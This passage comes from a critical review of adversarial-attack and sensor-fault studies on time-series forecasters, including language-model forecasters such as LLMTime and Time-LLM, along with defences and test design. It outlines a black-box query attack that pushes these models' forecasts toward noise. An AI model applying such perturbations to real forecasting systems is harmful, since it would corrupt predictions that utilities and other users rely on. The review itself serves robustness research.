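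Targeted attacks worked best when the target altered the whole forecast. When the target was a steady upward drift, the gradient attack moved TimesFM's forecast up to 80% of the way there. When the target changed only a quarter of the forecast, the attack moved it less than 30% of the way. With UniTS, attacks on a quarter of the forecast left it about seven times as far from the target as it started. This is poor evidence of robustness, because leaving the input unchanged would have kept the forecast closer to the target. Either the search went wrong or it optimized a different quantity from the one in the results.

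Longer inputs improved clean accuracy but made attacks stronger. When the attacker could change half of the readings, extending the input from 128 to 512 readings raised the error under attack more than sevenfold. However, this also let the attacker change 256 readings instead of 64, which doubles the largest possible $L_2$ norm of the perturbation. A test that kept the number of altered readings at 64 would show how much of the increase comes from the longer input itself.

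### Attacks on language models used as forecasters

LLMTime forecasts a series by writing it out as text and having a language model predict the digits that come next. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) attacked LLMTime running on four different language models. They also attacked Time-LLM, which adapts a language model to time series, and TimeGPT, a large model pretrained on time series from the start. For comparison, they attacked two ordinary forecasters, iTransformer and TimesNet. Each model received 96 readings and predicted the next 48.

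The attacker can query the model but cannot see its internals or the true future values. The attacker first sets a target forecast of random noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the input. They query the model with the clean input, then again after a small random change, and compare how far the two forecasts are from the target. They then move every reading up or down by the full budget, 2% of the dataset's mean, in the direction that the comparison suggests will bring the forecast closer to the target.

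This attack is weak if the attacker makes only one comparison, as the published formula implies. The attacker then chooses between one random pattern of ups and downs and its opposite. Against a linear forecaster that weights 96 readings equally, the better of the two would on average move the forecast only about 8% as far as the best possible pattern.

The table shows how much the attack and random noise of the same size each increase mean absolute error, averaged over two electricity transformer datasets and datasets of Istanbul traffic, weather and exchange rates.

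| Forecaster | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| LLMTime with GPT-3.5 | 6% | 26% |
| LLMTime with GPT-4 | 11% | 30% |
| LLMTime with LLaMA 2 | 6% | 12% |
| LLMTime with Mistral | 8% | 13% |
| Time-LLM with GPT-2 | 7% | 33% |
| TimeGPT | 3% | 25% |
| iTransformer | 6% | 10% |
| TimesNet | 1% | 4% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that forecasters based on language models are generally less robust than iTransformer and TimesNet. The averages support this for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-2, but LLaMA 2 and Mistral did only slightly worse than iTransformer. The comparison also doesn't isolate the type of model, because iTransformer and TimesNet trained on the full training set for each dataset, while Time-LLM trained on 10% of it and the others on none.

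Results also varied widely between datasets. The attack raised TimeGPT's error by 5% or less on three datasets, but by 51% on exchange rates and 65% on weather. The attack's budget, 2% of the mean, is large for exchange rates, which usually move by less than that in a day. In three of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, random noise did slightly more harm than the attack.

All the general-purpose language models in this test date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are out of date. A forecaster built on a 2026 language model might do better or worse. The attack was also weak, so even the older models could be more vulnerable than they appear in the table.

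### Structural faults

Sensors can fail in damaging ways without an attacker. *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 forecasters on six datasets with four kinds of simulated fault. The first is a brief disturbance in a single series, shifted or stretched in time. The second is a shock that breaks the usual relationships between series. In the third, the level, trend or seasonal pattern changes, and readings go missing around the change. The fourth starts at one sensor and spreads to others.

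A scoring rule places the faults where the series changes, near the peaks and troughs of its cycle, where it is volatile, or where hiding the readings would most alter a reference model's forecast. The faults do not adapt to the model under test. Each tested model received 336 readings, with and without the fault, and predicted the next 96.

Zhao and colleagues summarize robustness as

$$r = \frac{\text{mean squared error with faults}}{\text{mean squared error on clean data}} .$$

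A ratio of 1 means the faults did no harm. The ratio is computed for each of the six datasets and then averaged. The table also gives the absolute errors for eight of the 21 models.

| Model | Clean error | Error with faults | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS | 0.449 | 21.6 | 55 |
| TimesFM | 0.516 | 162.7 | 555 |
| iTransformer | 0.529 | 83.2 | 272 |
| Chronos | 0.613 | 165.6 | 513 |
| GRU | 0.680 | 0.775 | 1.14 |
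| Moirai | 0.682 | 153.1 | 366 |
| LSTM | 0.733 | 0.780 | 1.07 |
| Repeat the last reading | 1.238 | 129.5 | 106 |

Of the 21 models, the three foundation models, TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai, have the worst ratios and the largest absolute errors. Much of the gap in the ratios comes from the electricity dataset, which has 321 series. TimesFM's clean error on that dataset was small, and its ratio reached 2,090. Without that dataset, the average ratios fall to 248 for TimesFM, 231 for Chronos and 188 for Moirai. These are still the three worst, compared with 147 for a simple linear model.

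TimesFM ranked second by squared error and first by absolute error on clean data. Chronos ranked 11th and Moirai 13th by squared error, so Zhao and colleagues' description of the foundation models as the most accurate on clean data fits only TimesFM. The foundation models' robustness rankings also depend on how the increase in error is summarized. By median percentage increase, which gives less weight to extreme cases, Moirai ranks 10th, Chronos 17th and TimesFM 18th, and iTransformer is last.

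Two kinds of fault caused almost all the damage. Pattern changes combined with missing readings raised the median error by 87,000% for TimesFM, and sensor faults that spread raised it by about 10,000%. Brief disturbances and broken relationships raised no model's median error by more than 18%. Zhao and colleagues count an error at least ten times the error on clean data as a catastrophic failure. They found 884 such failures, 537 from changed patterns and 347 from spreading faults.

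If the data are standardized, as is usual for these datasets, a squared error of 160 corresponds to a typical miss of almost 13 standard deviations. Repeating the last reading gives an error of 129.5, so the final readings must often have been very far from their true level. Many modern forecasting models subtract the input's average before forecasting and add it back afterwards, which may help explain the large errors. If a fault raises all the readings by 12 standard deviations, such a model also raises its forecast by 12, adding about 144 to the squared error.

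Whether that response is a mistake depends on what caused the shift. The benchmark always scores a forecast against the original, undisturbed future, which is right for a broken sensor. But if demand really had moved to a new level, later readings would stay there, and the model that followed the change would forecast better. The first case is an additive outlier and the second is an innovation outlier, and the benchmark scores every fault as additive.

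It also helps explain the strong results of the LSTM and GRU, two older types of neural network that process readings in sequence. Their internal units saturate, so very large inputs may have little further effect on the forecast. That protects them from a faulty sensor, but it could also make them miss a real jump in demand. On clean data, the LSTM's error was about 40% higher than TimesFM's, and the GRU's was about 30% higher.

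Zhao and colleagues report that clean accuracy and robustness are negatively correlated across the 21 models, with a rank correlation of −0.54. Part of this correlation comes from their robustness measure, which, like the ratio that Zhang and colleagues use, makes a model with a smaller clean error look less robust than another that performs equally well under the fault. The separate correlations for each fault type are more useful. Model rankings on clean and faulted data agreed closely for the two mild fault types (0.93 and 0.95) and hardly at all for the two severe ones (0.03 and 0.06). Clean accuracy is therefore a poor guide to performance under severe faults, but these figures don't show that more accurate models perform worse under them.

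### What defences achieve, and at what cost

Adversarial training is the most common defence. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta (2024) tried it on an LSTM that predicted a household's daily power use. The data ranged from 0 to 1, and the attacker could change each value by between 0.05 and 0.25. A one-step gradient attack raised the root mean squared error (RMSE) from about 0.076 to between 0.117 and 0.375, and an iterative attack to between 0.129 and 0.458.

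After adversarial training, the error on attacked data was 0.085 for the one-step attack and 0.095 for the iterative one. The training made forecasts on clean data only slightly less accurate. The error on clean data was 0.076 after training on one-step attacks and 0.080 after training on iterative ones.

On the second dataset, which records the condition of hard disks, the LSTM had to predict how many days remained before a disk failed. Adversarial training with the iterative attack cut the error on attacked data to 0.013, but it also cut the error on clean data from 0.072 to 0.013. The defence alone is unlikely to have made clean forecasts more than five times as accurate. The original model may have needed more training, in which case some of the apparent robustness comes from better forecasting in general.

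Krishan and colleagues also tried perturbing the network's gradients during training. This reduced the error in most cases, but under the weakest one-step attack on the disk data the error was at least 0.142, higher than the undefended model's 0.124.

Other forms of adversarial training can reduce accuracy on clean data more, as mini-max training did in Liu, Park and colleagues' tests on Wikipedia data. Adversarial training is hard to apply to large pretrained models because it requires so much computation. Liu, Jiang and colleagues suggest filtering or anomaly detection instead, but they test neither.

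A moving-target defence keeps several models and changes which ones make the forecast, so an attacker cannot prepare for a single fixed model. *MorphStrata* (Bhardwaj, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) builds its version from copies of one trained Transformer, adding random noise to the weights in only one part of each copy, such as the attention layers. Each copy then gets adversarial training. For every forecast, the defence picks some of the copies at random and averages their predictions.

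The table shows the RMSE at the largest budget, where the attacker can change each value by up to half the data's full range. The "plain pool" uses the same procedure but adds noise to all the weights.

| Data and attack | No defence | Plain pool | MorphStrata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appliance energy, one step | 0.107 | 0.084 | 0.081 |
| Appliance energy, iterative | 3.865 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Electricity load, one step | 0.298 | 0.159 | 0.150 |
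| Electricity load, iterative | 0.396 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| Jena weather, one step | 0.159 | 0.072 | 0.303 |
| Jena weather, iterative | 0.434 | 0.143 | 0.141 |

Both pools greatly reduced the damage from the iterative attack at this budget. But at the smallest budget on the weather data, both had higher errors than the undefended model, about 0.14 compared with 0.13. Against the one-step attack on the same data, MorphStrata's error was nearly twice the undefended model's.

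That one-step attack is mostly random noise. It first moves each value by a random amount of up to half the range, then takes a gradient step of only 0.02. The results therefore measure sensitivity to noise more than resistance to crafted attacks. On the appliance data, MorphStrata's error under this attack stayed at 0.081 whether the budget was 0.1 or 0.5, and at the smaller budget it was already 22% below the undefended model's error. An ensemble that simply forecast better on clean data would produce the same pattern.

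Bhardwaj and colleagues do not report errors on clean data, so it is unknown how much ordinary accuracy their defense loses. Training it took between 6 and 91 times as long as training the base model. On the appliance data with the iterative attack, training time rose from under two minutes to 159. They also did not test one adversarially trained model on its own, so the benefit could come entirely from adversarial training and none of it from switching between models.

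### How the test designs limit the conclusions

The five studies differ in four choices that matter for forecasting.

| Study | One value per timestamp across windows | Attacker knows the future | Recursive forecasts | Defence faced an adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | No | No | Three of six models | No defence tested |
| Liu and colleagues | No | No | LLMTime yes, others vary | No defence tested |
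| Zhao and colleagues | No | No attacker | Some of the 21 models | No defence tested |
| Krishan and colleagues | Electricity yes, disks no | Yes | No | None reported |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Left to future work |

A test that alters each window separately probably overstates the average damage that someone tampering with a meter could do. Each input in the electricity test by Krishan and colleagues covers a single day, so no reading appears in two inputs. The test therefore avoids this problem, but it cannot show what happens when windows overlap.

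Krishan et al. and Bhardwaj et al. compute their attacks from the true future values, and neither group measures how much weaker the attacks would be without them. The attacks of Zhang et al. and Liu et al. don't need those values because they push the model's output away from its clean forecast or towards a chosen sequence, so an attacker could run them in real time.

The last column matters most for the defences. An attacker who knows that a utility uses a pool of models can attack the pool's average forecast, and an attacker who has a copy of an adversarially trained model can compute new changes to its inputs. Until someone runs these attacks, the low errors show only that the defences stop attacks that were not designed against them.

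### Are overlap and feedback to blame?

These tests are good evidence that some forecasters are vulnerable. They don't show that dependence between observations or recursion causes the vulnerability, because no two of the tested models differ in only one of these respects.

The effect of dependence on robustness is hard to isolate because a forecaster is supposed to use dependence. If the readings were independent, the best forecast would be a constant, and no change to the input could move it. In an AR(1) series with a coefficient of 0.9, the best one-step forecast moves by 0.09 when an attacker adds 0.1 to the latest reading. An accurate forecaster of a dependent series must therefore be somewhat sensitive to its input. A fair experiment would simulate several series with the same variance but different amounts of dependence, train the same network on each, and measure how much further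 its forecasts move than the best possible forecasts. If the network's forecast moved by 0.5 in the AR(1) example, the excess would be 0.41.

Bhardwaj and colleagues come somewhat close to isolating the effect of dependence by using two synthetic datasets, one with strong, slowly fading dependence and one with much weaker dependence. Under the iterative attack, the undefended model's error was larger on the strongly dependent dataset at the smallest attack budget (0.31 compared with 0.25) but smaller at the largest (0.64 compared with 0.88). However, the datasets also differ in their cycles, noise and trends, and without the model's errors on unattacked data, we cannot tell how much of each figure the attack caused.

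Overlap is easier to test. An experiment would hold the model, the data, the limit on changes to each reading and the search method fixed, and vary only whether a reading can take different values in different windows. Su and colleagues' comparison on TimesNet is the closest example. In that comparison, overlap made the attack much weaker on average when the attacker could alter each reading only once.

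To test the effect of recursion, an experimenter would train two versions of one network on the same data with the same lookback window, one that predicts all 48 steps at once and one that predicts a single step at a time and feeds each prediction back as input. The two would need similar accuracy on clean data, and the attack on the recursive version would have to compute gradients through the whole loop. Repeating the training several times would show whether any difference in robustness exceeds the variation between training runs.

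A further test on the recursive model could measure the effect of feedback directly. After finding the attack, the experimenter would run the model again with the altered readings but feed back the predictions from the clean run. Any difference in the forecasts between this run and the full attack must come from feedback. In the earlier AR(2) example, this test would show that feedback reduces the attack's effect on Thursday's forecast.

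None of the five studies makes this comparison, and their results show no clear pattern. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the models most and least affected by the gradient attack are both recursive. Under SimBA, the recursive models' errors rose by 43% to 224% and the others' by 7% to 135%. These models also differ in size, training data and how they scale their inputs. The label "recursive" can also mislead, because a model that outputs 48 or more steps per pass doesn't feed any of its predictions back in during a 48-step forecast.

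Zhang and colleagues found that the relative increase in error was smaller at longer horizons in most cases. The exception was Moirai, which does not forecast recursively. If recursion were the main cause of the increase, longer forecasts should show a larger one, because feedback has more steps in which to act. The results are only weak evidence against recursion as the main cause, because long forecasts are less accurate to begin with, which lowers the relative increase, and because the longer forecasts used 256 input readings instead of 128.

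Hassanzadeh and colleagues' study of Pangu-Weather comes closest to a controlled comparison. Versions of the model with shorter time steps, and so more rounds of feedback, amplified small changes faster. Those changes were not attacks, but a similar test with optimized changes to the starting state would show whether the number of feedback steps also matters in attacks.
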